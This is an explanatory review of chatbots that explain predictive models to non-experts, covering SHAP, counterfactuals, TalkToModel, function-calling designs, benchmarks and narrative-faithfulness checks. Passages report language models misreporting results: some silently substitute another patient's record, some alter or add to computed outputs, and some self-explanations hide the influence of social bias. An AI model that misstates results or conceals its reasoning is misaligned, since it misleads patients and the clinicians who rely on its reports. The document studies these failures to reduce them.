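# Chatbots that explain and steer predictive models for non-experts: how they work, and the evidence on usefulness and pitfalls

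## What does it mean to explain a model's prediction to a non-expert?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to turn facts about a case into a score or a class, such as a patient's risk of disease or a loan decision. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. The resulting model can be accurate but hard to understand, because a large model may combine its inputs in ways that no one can trace by eye. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make these predictions understandable to people. One branch uses chatbots, so that people can ask about a score in ordinary words.

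Explaining a prediction through a chatbot involves three pieces of software. The predictive model computes the score. An explanation method, a separate algorithm, computes facts about that score, such as how much each input contributed to it. The chatbot, built on a large language model, interprets the person's question and words the answer. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, in which a language model translates the question into a command and a separate engine runs the explanation methods. Each part can fail on its own. The score may be wrong, the explanation method may be wrong about the score, and the chatbot may misreport what the method found.

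In this field, a non-expert is someone without training in machine learning, who may know the subject of the predictions very well. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, give road-safety managers, clinicians and energy traders as examples. They describe a typical failure in which engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the prediction, while the decision-maker wants to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether to trust the underlying data.

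### One patient, one score

An invented heart-risk model, simple enough to check by hand, illustrates the main ideas. The model gives people 30 points on average, and a score of 50 or more counts as high risk. It adds 0.5 points per year of age, 2 per point of body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and 12 for smoking, and it subtracts 1.5 for each weekly hour of exercise. The average person is 50 years old, has a BMI of 27 and exercises 3 hours a week, and a quarter of people smoke. One patient is 60, smokes, has a BMI of 33 and exercises 1 hour a week. The model gives this patient 59 points, which counts as high risk.

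Feature attribution explains a score of 59 by assigning each input, or feature, a share of the gap between that score and the average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common version in this literature. If a model adds up weighted features and those features are independent of one another, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average.

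| Feature | Patient | Average | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 33 | 27 | 2 × 6 | +12 |
| Smoking | 1 (yes) | 0.25 | 12 × 0.75 | +9 |
| Age | 60 | 50 | 0.5 × 10 | +5 |
| Exercise | 1 hour | 3 hours | −1.5 × −2 | +3 |

The four values sum to 29, and 30 + 29 = 59.

Most models in use are not plain sums, and for them the general definition is needed. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players:

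$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction for people who share this patient's values on the features in *S*. We start out knowing nothing about the patient, so our best guess is the average score. We then reveal the patient's features one at a time and record how much the expected score rises or falls at each step. We repeat this for every possible order (24 orders for four features) and average the changes for each feature. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

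In the heart-risk model, every order gives the same answer, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. Averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the model also gave 8 extra points to smokers with a BMI above 30, and that a quarter of people had such a BMI, whether or not they smoked. The average person would then get half a point from this bonus and the patient would get all 8, leaving a difference of 7.5 points to divide between smoking and BMI. Whichever feature comes first raises the expected score by 1.5 points and the second raises it by 6, so each gets 3.75 points when averaged over the orders.

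Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by proving that, among methods that write a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only this one has three properties: the effects add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature whose contribution grows from one model to the next never loses credit. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of groups *S* doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates them. The estimates often assume that features are independent, which age, weight and exercise rarely are.

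### What would have to change

The patient may care less about the 59 than about getting below 50. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case for which the model would have given a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the system works internally. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant and prefers the smallest change that produces the new result, the "closest possible world". They add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

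For the heart patient, one counterfactual is to stop smoking, which lowers the score by 12 points to 47, no longer high risk. Others are a BMI of 28 (49 points), or a BMI of 31 together with 5 hours of exercise (also 49). Being 41 years old would also take the patient out of high risk, but it is useless as advice because patients can't change their age.

The SHAP value for smoking is 9, but quitting lowers the model's score by 12 points. Both numbers are correct, because SHAP compares the patient with an average in which a quarter of people smoke, while the counterfactual compares the patient with a non-smoker. A chatbot that treated the 9 as the gain from quitting would predict a score of 50 and wrongly tell the patient that the model would still rate their risk as high. BMI has the largest SHAP value, but smoking is the only feature for which a single yes-or-no change is enough to bring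 the score out of the high range. These results describe the model's score. They don't show whether quitting would also change the patient's weight, or how much it would lower the real risk of heart disease, which are causal questions.

A what-if query is the simplest tool of all. The person names a change, and the software runs the model again. A counterfactual search works in the opposite direction, from the wanted result back to a change. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted such requests into a bank of user questions, each matched to the methods that can answer it, and tried the bank out in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank therefore reflects research literature and designers' experience more than the words of laypeople. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends using it to start from users' questions and choose the methods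 afterwards. Applied to the heart patient, it gives this:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my score high? | Feature attribution | BMI +12, smoking +9, age +5, exercise +3 |
| What if I exercised 4 hours a week? | What-if query | 54.5, still high risk |
| What would get me out of high risk? | Counterfactual | Stop smoking: 47 |
| How much could change without altering the result? | Search for the limit | BMI could fall to 28.5 and the result would stay "high" |
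| How does the model work in general? | Global explanation | The four weights |
| How often is it wrong? | Performance records | Not in the score or the weights |

European law has moved towards the same kind of answer. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, but that telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be one.

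### Why researchers expected dialogue to help

All of these answers could be given on a printed page, so using a conversation needs a separate justification. The most influential one comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which reviews how philosophers and psychologists understand explanation between people. Miller found that people ask contrastive questions, wanting to know why one result occurred rather than another. They expect one or two selected causes and seldom want the full list. They also treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes.

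The right answer depends on the comparison the patient has in mind. Suppose the patient has a neighbour who is also 60 and smokes, but has an average BMI and exercises an average amount. The neighbour scores 44. If "why am I high risk?" means "why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is BMI (12 points) and exercise (3 points). Smoking is not part of it, since they both smoke. A standard SHAP chart compares everybody with the average person and doesn't let the reader choose another comparison.

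Miller builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton, for whom an explanation closes a gap in the listener's knowledge and so follows the ordinary rules of conversation. It should be truthful and relevant, and give as much as the listener needs and no more. In one experiment that Miller reports in support of this view, participants had to explain why a boy had assaulted someone after a school fight, and they chose different causes depending on what they thought the listener already knew. In another, participants predicted a student's grades from weekly hours of study. Irrelevant extra details made their predictions less extreme, apparently because people assume that whatever they are told is relevant. The effect vanished when the experimenters said they had picked the details at random. In a chart with twenty bars, the irrelevant ones could plausibly weaken the influence of the two that matter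 in the same way, though the experiment didn't involve a model's output.

Miller adds that none of this requires natural language, because a person can ask a question by clicking on a picture and get a picture as the answer. So the theory supports interactive explanations, and a chatbot is one way to provide them.

The argument for explaining predictions in language rests more on what practitioners have asked for. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with 14 medical doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who work with financial decision models. Of these 26 people, 24 brought up interactive dialogue unprompted, and 25 said that full conversations with a model were important. They imagined the model as "another colleague" they could ask for reasons. Twenty-four wanted the system to state how accurate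 its explanations are, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them.

These numbers are strong, but they come from an unusual group. Every interviewee already used SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one prediction), although 11 understood the technical details of LIME and nobody understood those of any other method. A heart patient who has never seen a SHAP chart may want something else. The interviewees were also describing a tool they hoped for, and their wish for conversation is weak evidence that conversation works. Several of the interviewers later built TalkToModel.

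Few dialogue-based explanation systems existed in February 2023, when Mindlin, Beer and colleagues searched the literature for *Beyond one-shot explanations* (2025). They screened 1,339 publications and kept 15. Most of the 15 systems answered some form of "why" question, and none produced free-form text. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a scoping review of 48 user studies, starts from the observation that the evidence for the benefits of interactive explanations is unclear.

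### Faithful and plausible

A fluent explanation can convince people even when it misdescribes how the model works, and this risk is greater than with a bar chart. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. "Your score is high mainly because of your blood pressure" would be plausible to the heart patient but unfaithful, because blood pressure is not one of the model's inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

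Asking people whether an explanation is good cannot establish that it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because people who could tell how the model had reasoned would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation improves people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when words are highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights do not show how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and that researchers should therefore measure how faithful an explanation is.

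The problem is hardest when a language model explains its own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compared the concepts that such explanations imply were influential with the ones that actually were, and found cases where the explanation hid the influence of social bias. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly interfaces may make explanations more plausible but less faithful, and as of November 2026 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Explanations are easier to check when a chatbot talks about a separate predictive model, because anyone with access to the heart-risk model can run it again without the smoking and see whether the score is 47. This check is possible only if the chatbot takes its numbers from the model or an explanation method instead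 of making up a likely-sounding story.

### Four things a user may want

A faithful explanation can still fail the person who asked for it, depending on what they wanted. Some people want to understand the model. A common test of this understanding is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for new cases. For example, a patient who understands the heart-risk model can work out that a BMI of 30 would bring the score to 53.

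Others want to act, and need steps that are feasible as well as sufficient. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a scenario, adapted from studies of older adults, in which an explanation doesn't provide such steps. A 72-year-old woman asks her health app why it flagged a pattern for her doctor. It replies with her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. The reply is accurate, but she reads it twice and doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment.

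A third aim is to help people judge when to trust the prediction. SHAP values alone cannot show this, because they add up to 59 whether or not 59 is a good estimate of the patient's risk. But they can help a person who has outside knowledge. For example, if the patient is a weightlifter whose high BMI comes from muscle, the 12 points for BMI are a reason to doubt the prediction. A confident, well-written explanation may also encourage over-reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

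Finally, a person may want to correct the data or the model. Wachter and colleagues say that one purpose of an explanation is to give people grounds to contest a decision, along with helping them understand it and learn how to change it. If the clinic recorded 1 hour of exercise and the true figure is 4, the corrected score is 54.5, which is still high risk. The weightlifter's record is correct, but the weightlifter objects to how much weight the model puts on BMI. Changing that weight would also change other patients' scores.

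## How does a chatbot get from a question to an answer about the model?

Suppose the heart patient types, "Why is my risk high, and what if I stopped smoking?" The right answer gives the patient's four SHAP values and the what-if result, a score of 47. The chatbot first has to recognise two requests in one sentence, work out whose record "my" refers to, and turn "stopped smoking" into a changed value in that record. It then has to run an explanation method for the first request, run the predictive model for the second, and put the results into sentences. The main designs differ in how much of this they leave to a language model.

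### A parser, a grammar and templates

TalkToModel, the system that Slack and colleagues built, uses a language model only to interpret the question. The model translates the question into a small formal language, similar to the database language SQL, with operations for selecting people, changing a feature, predicting and explaining. If the patient's record has the number 7, the translation (called a parse) would look roughly like this:

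```
filter id 7 and explain
filter id 7 and change smoking to no and predict
```

An execution engine runs these commands, and the system puts the results into fixed templates. The language model isn't involved in either step, so it can't change a number or add a reason.

An ordinary language model hasn't been trained on this formal language, so Slack and colleagues trained an existing model, T5, on pairs of questions and parses. They wrote sample questions with blanks, and software filled the blanks with the feature names and values of a given dataset, producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. As the trained model generates a parse, the software blocks any word that the grammar doesn't allow next. Every parse is therefore a valid command, but it may not match what the user asked.

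To measure how often the parser is wrong, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to reword them. Removing poor rewordings left 536 questions. The best parser got the parse exactly right for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. For questions whose parse had a structure absent from the training examples, accuracy fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%, respectively. The patient's question joins a "why" to a "what if", so the parser is more likely to get it right if the training examples contained that combination.

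Follow-up questions are another weak point. The grammar handles them with operations that look up the last selection or command. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A user asked a diabetes model what would happen if a person's glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the person's BMI to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. The model predicted no diabetes with a glucose of 105. The template stated both values, so a careful reader could have noticed the mistake.

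The execution engine can also introduce errors, because it has to decide which method answers a "why" question. Unless the user asks for a particular one, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME and keeps the one that does best on a test. The test disturbs the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

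Here *f(x)* is the model's output for the person, *m* has a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the others, and *ε* is small random noise, drawn 10,000 times. The software computes the formula for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the results. The total should be high if the method's top features are the ones that matter.

Methods do well on this test if they capture how much the prediction changes when the person's current values change slightly. SHAP measures something a little different. A patient who exercises the average 3 hours a week has a SHAP value of zero for exercise, yet each extra hour would still lower the score by 1.5 points. So the method that does best may answer a slightly different question from the one the patient had in mind.

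### What TalkToModel's users could do with it

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool that presents explanation methods in a point-and-click display. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, 43 of whom had no experience of machine learning beyond reading about it online, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. For example, they had to say whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient's prediction, and how many people the model had wrongly predicted to be free of diabetes.

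Slack and colleagues highlight two favourable figures in their published abstract, which come from different groups and questions. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Of the professionals, 85% (11 of 13) found TalkToModel easier to use, but only 7 of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it. One professional said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

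The results on the questions themselves are more informative:

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, both groups | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

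The healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with the chatbot and about 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions are counted as wrong. But the questions required finding a fact, and the chatbot states such facts outright. Nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, both about the most important features for one person. The study is good evidence that people look things up faster and more accurately in a chat. It didn't test whether they could predict what the model would do with a new patient.

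The advantage also depends on what people ask. Slack and colleagues found that TalkToModel failed to follow the conversation in only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave it to 30 laypeople with the same diabetes data, only 59% of the participants' answers were correct. Nguyen's team had deliberately included some questions that relied on earlier turns, which the grammar handles worst.

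### Letting a general language model choose the tool

Most recent systems replace the trained parser with function calling. A developer gives a general language model a list of programs, describing what each one does and which inputs it needs. The language model outputs the name of a program and its inputs, and the software runs that program. Usually, the result then goes back to the language model, which writes the answer. Developers don't have to write a grammar or train a parser for each new dataset.

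SimXAI works this way, with 11 functions based on the question bank of Liao and colleagues. For every message, the language model first decides whether it needs a function. If it does, it picks one and fills in the inputs from the message. It looks for any missing input earlier in the conversation and asks the user if it isn't there. For the heart patient, it should call one function to explain the score and another to recompute it as if the patient didn't smoke.

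Errors can occur at each of these decisions. The language model may call no function and answer from its general knowledge of heart disease, giving plausible reasons that are not based on this predictive model. It may choose the wrong function or the wrong inputs. It may also misstate correct results. For instance, if it called only the explanation function, it could present smoking's SHAP value as the gain from quitting.

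Nguyen and colleagues measured two of these risks. The language model picked the right function for 86% of 462 single questions and 88% of 26 questions in short conversations. In two sets of longer, computer-generated conversations, with 71 questions in all, it did so for 92.5% and 96%. These figures measure only the choice of function, not the inputs, so they are more lenient than TalkToModel's exact-match scores. To test the wording, the researchers gave the language model known function outputs. The outputs fully supported its answers in 93.6% of cases on one dataset and 91.5% on the other. The rest of the answers changed the result or added something to it. The language model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test how much better a larger one would do.

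In the trial with 30 laypeople, Nguyen and colleagues replaced only TalkToModel's language layer, and each participant used both versions. Participants were right on 92.1% of the questions they answered with the new version, which used function calling, and 59.0% with the original. When "unable to answer" counted as wrong, the figures were 84.1% and 53.3%. Twenty-four of the 30 preferred the new version. Because the predictive model and explanation methods stayed the same, the gain came from understanding the questions better and wording the answers better, but the trial didn't measure those two effects separately.

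Accuracy also depends on which language model chooses the functions. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) built a function-calling chatbot for a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. In one test case, the user asks to see record 38 and then writes, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The chatbot should make two calls, a prediction and a counterfactual search, both for record 38. On sets of 100 such cases, accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across four language models. Krjutškov and colleagues compare the 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two figures come from different questions about different datasets. Three energy specialists also tried the chatbot and a dashboard. They answered every question correctly with the chatbot and 93% correctly with the dashboard, a difference of one answer. All three had used the dashboard first.

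A fixed list of functions limits what people can ask. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) loosens this limit by combining ready-made tools with new ones that the language model generates during the conversation. The system proposes a plan to the user, who can have it try again if the answer is unsatisfactory. The new tools cover more questions, but they may compute the wrong thing, and a heart patient cannot check them. Nguyen and colleagues object that users will be satisfied with any plausible answer, correct or not.

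### When a correct answer leaves a misunderstanding in place

Even if every step works, the person may draw a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine laypeople about explanations of a credit decision. The participants read the explanations correctly when the answer was shown, but when it wasn't, they usually made up a rule to get one. Four of the nine thought a feature's negative contribution showed which way the applicant should change that feature. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual had mattered most for the original score.

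For the heart patient, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that smoking contributed most to the score because quitting is the smallest change that would move the patient out of high risk, when BMI contributed more.

Xuan and colleagues then gave the participants a function-calling chatbot that sent each question to the right explanation method, but the misreadings often persisted. One participant read a correct ranking of the features and still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones, because nothing in the chatbot's answer had contradicted that belief. Xuan and colleagues therefore revised the chatbot so that, before answering, it compares the question with a written description of what the explanation on the screen can and can't support. If the two don't match, the chatbot first explains why the explanation can't answer the question and then presents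 one that can.

### Keeping the results away from the language model

TalkToModel's templates kept results from being altered, and function calling gave up that protection in return for flexibility. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) combines the two approaches. It adapts the Explainability Assistant to a model that predicts heart disease and changes what happens after the function call.

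In their version, the language model must respond to every message with a list of function calls and a short description of what it is about to do. For the heart patient, the description might be "I will retrieve the reasons for your score and recompute it without smoking." The hospital's server runs the functions, and fixed templates display the results below the description. The language model never receives those results, even in later turns. It receives only the user's messages, its own earlier function calls and the descriptions of the functions.

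Barbu and colleagues chose this design mainly for privacy, since an outside company usually runs the language model. Patient records and SHAP values stay on the server, although anything the patient types still goes to the company. The design also prevents the language model from misreporting a result, because the patient sees the same number that the explanation method returns, such as 9 for smoking.

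The drawback is that nobody tailors the answer. A language model that had the results could point out that 47 is below the threshold of 50, mention only the two causes that matter most, or explain why smoking's share is 9 points when quitting would save 12. Here, someone has to write every such sentence in advance. And if the patient follows up with "Why is the second one so high?", the language model can't tell what the second one is, because it never received the list. One participant in the user study asked for the single most important factor and complained of getting ranked tables. That complaint is consistent with Miller's finding that people expect one or two selected causes.

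The design also doesn't check the first step. If the language model calls the wrong function, or the right one for the wrong person, it can't detect the mistake from the result.

### A benchmark of 343 turns

Barbu and colleagues therefore tested how reliably six language models choose functions and inputs. They wrote a small set of example messages, had one language model expand it and another screen the additions, and then corrected every case by hand. The resulting 343 turns include plain requests, requests with a missing input, requests that conflict with the earlier conversation and requests that no function can serve. The main measure, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns in which the language model got both the functions and their inputs right. It ranged from 72 to 90 per cent. The table shows it for all turns and for three of the harder kinds.

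| Language model | All turns (343) | Missing input (34) | Conflict with earlier conversation (15) | Detail carried over from earlier turn (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mixture of experts | 89.8 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 4, dense | 89.5 | 91.2 | 20.0 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9 | 82.4 | 13.3 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8 | 61.8 | 53.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
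| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0 | 64.7 | 40.0 | 63.2 |

The two Gemma models have almost the same overall score but fail in opposite ways. The mixture-of-experts version tends to ask when something is unclear, so it sometimes asks for a detail the user has already given. The dense version acts on the most likely interpretation. This works well when it needs details from earlier turns, but badly when the request contradicts those details. Several of the six models are light and inexpensive, and the benchmark doesn't show how larger ones would do.

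When a user asked about a patient without saying which one, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user, which is particularly worrying in a medical setting. If the heart patient's question went through such a system, the server would compute a correct explanation of someone else's score, and the templates would display it unchanged. The only clue would be the patient number in the list of function calls. An app for patients could prevent this by restricting the conversation to the user's own record from the start.

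Some language models also mishandled requests that should not have led to a function call. Some answered an unclear question by listing everything the system can do, when a short clarifying question would have helped. Some treated questions about treatment or prognosis as requests for data and ran a series of explanation functions, and Kimi once called a function that didn't exist. For such requests, the user has only the language model's text to go on. A seventh language model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded those texts from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.73 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.94 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma. It had also generated many of the test cases, so its grades are weaker evidence than the hand-checked function calls.

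### Five people, two interfaces

Barbu and colleagues ran the chatbot on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the user study because that model's service was more stable. They compared the chatbot with the dashboard that Slack and colleagues had used. Both tools explained the same decision tree, which predicted correctly for 80% of 60 test patients, and offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. Ten people with a healthcare background took part online. The researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation. The remaining five, mostly students in health subjects, answered six questions with each tool.

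All five could use either tool to find a patient's prediction and see how a single change would affect it. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five correctly answered resting blood pressure in the chat. On the dashboard, which showed a different patient, all five named the feature that ranks highest across all patients, and two said they weren't sure which ranking the question meant.

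This confuses local importance (for one person) with global importance (for the whole model), and the two can differ widely. The heart patient's neighbour has an average BMI, so BMI adds nothing to the neighbour's score, even if it is the most influential feature overall. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, while the chatbot answered for the patient the user had named. The healthcare workers in Slack and colleagues' study also made many of their dashboard mistakes on questions about one person's top features, which makes the pattern more credible than it would be from five people alone.

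The chatbot confused one participant about which model made the predictions. Asked what kind of model it was, the participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model behind the chat. Every prediction had come from the decision tree, which the user never sees at work. Someone who makes this mistake will judge the heart-disease prediction by their opinion of chatbots rather than by how often the decision tree is right.

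Participants rated the chatbot higher for ease of use, clarity and their own sense of understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. Ratings for trust and willingness to use the tool again were equal. The three interviewees all wanted a single tool combining the chat with the dashboard's charts.

A study of five people can show that a problem exists, but it gives almost no information about how common the problem is. If one of the five mistakes the chatbot for the classifier, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar users who would do the same runs from under 1% to about 72%. Even the clearest difference between the tools is weak statistical evidence. Four people got the importance question right only in the chat, and nobody got it right only on the dashboard. If the two tools were equally good, a split that lopsided, in either direction, would still occur one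 time in eight. The patients and some of the questions also differed between the tools.

### Training a language model to talk about explanations

Another approach gives the chatbot no functions. For *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a chatbot that could discuss explanations of image classifiers with laypeople, but only 60 suitable human conversations existed. They had LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images, write 2,000 conversations about such explanations and then trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. A penalty on words it had already used kept the conversations varied, and a second model removed answers that it classified as factually wrong. The second model classified about 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so some false statements probably ended up in the training data. The chatbot can explain what SHAP is or what a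 highlighted region means, but it can't run the predictive model. If the heart patient asked such a chatbot about quitting smoking, any new score it gave would be a guess.

### Which errors each design allows

| Error | Trained parser, templates (TalkToModel) | Function calling, language model words the result (SimXAI) | Function calling, templates (Barbu and colleagues' design) | Trained on synthetic conversations |
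|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the wrong program, or the right one for the wrong person | Yes, mostly with new combinations and follow-ups | Yes | Yes, and the language model can't notice it from the result | Runs no program |
| Explanation method misdescribes the predictive model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the explanation under discussion |
| Wording changes a result or adds to it | No | Yes, in 6 to 9% of answers in one test | Not in the displayed results | Yes |
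| Answers from general knowledge without running anything | No | Yes | Only in the accompanying text | Always |
| User draws a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support | Yes | Yes, less likely with a check like the one Xuan and colleagues added | Yes | Yes |

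## Does the chatbot's explanation match what the model did?

A chatbot that only fills in templates can't misreport a result. Most current systems let a language model write the answer, so someone has to check that the answer agrees with the result. Researchers usually compare the answer with the output of the explanation method, such as a SHAP table, and assume that this output describes the predictive model correctly. An answer can therefore pass the check and still repeat an error from the explanation method.

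### Comparing a narrative with its SHAP table

Suppose a language model receives the heart patient's SHAP table and writes this:

> Your risk is high mainly because you are 60. Your BMI of 33 also raises it, and so does smoking. You exercise for only 1 hour a week, which lowers your risk slightly.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic check for such narratives. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP table and notes each feature's rank (how important it appears to be), sign (whether it raises or lowers the score) and value (such as the patient's age or BMI). Ordinary code then compares these notes with the table. Each cell below gives the narrative's version first and the correct one second.

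| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 / 3 | + / + | 60 / 60 |
| BMI | 2 / 1 | + / + | 33 / 33 |
| Smoking | 3 / 2 | + / + | yes / yes |
| Exercise | 4 / 4 | − / + | 1 hour / 1 hour |
| **Accuracy** | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The same formula gives all three accuracies:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n - n_{\varnothing}} \sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}$$

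Here *n* is the number of features in the narrative, *x* is what the narrative gives for a feature, and *x\** is the correct entry. *δ* is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The *n*∅ features for which the narrative gives nothing are not counted. If the text had said only "very little exercise", value accuracy would be 3 out of 3.

Rank accuracy can penalize one mistake several times. Moving age from third place to first also pushed BMI and smoking down a place, so three of the four ranks were wrong. The sign error is worse for the patient, who might conclude that exercising less is good for the score. The mistake is easy to make because exercise lowers the score in this model, yet its SHAP value here is positive. It is positive only because this patient exercises less than average.

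The extraction method uses code for the comparison. Having a language model grade the whole narrative would be simpler, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that such graders reproduce people's judgements of broad qualities and are weaker at checking numbers.

The three accuracies don't penalise omissions. A text that mentioned only BMI and smoking could score 100% on all three, even though those two features account for only 21 of the 29 points above average (72%). *NEURON* (2026), a clinical explanation system, measures this share separately, and its narratives covered 94% of the SHAP attribution.

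The check also ignores anything the language model says beyond what is in the table. If the narrative wrongly presented smoking's 9 points as the gain from quitting, the check would still mark its rank, sign and value for smoking as correct.

### How reliable is the check?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the method in December 2024, using GPT-4o for the extraction. They created 60 narratives that were certain to be wrong by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before a language model wrote the text. The method flagged all 60. They then ran it on 60 narratives they had written by hand from correct tables, and it flagged eight. Seven of those contained real mistakes or wording too vague to interpret. The eighth was the only false alarm among the 53 correct narratives.

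Shuffling a table usually introduces several errors at once, so this test shows that the method catches badly wrong narratives, but it is weaker evidence that the method catches a single reversed sign. People also make sign errors. About 97% of the signs in the hand-written narratives were correct, compared with between 96% and almost 100% for the four language models in the study.

### Finding and repairing errors

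Software that finds these errors can also send them back for correction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a loop in which a language model acting as the writer produces the narrative and an evaluator extracts its ranks, signs and values. If any of these don't match the SHAP table, the writer gets a list of the errors and tries again. For the heart patient, the list would include a sign error for exercise. In some versions a critic adds the correction, for example that the narrative should say low exercise raised the risk.

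He and Martens started with 100 narratives that DeepSeek-V3 wrote about five datasets. They chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and no critic, the number of narratives with a detected error fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99%, and sign accuracy from about 96% to 100%. Value accuracy was about 99% from the start. Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama did better when given the correct answer, while GPT-5 did about equally well either way. The next table shows results before and after two rewrites for the version in which simple rules write the corrections.

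| Language model in all roles | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Narratives still flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7 → 98.0% | 95.2 → 99.0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2 → 97.8% | 96.0 → 98.0% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5 → 96.0% | 95.7 → 99.7% | 8 |
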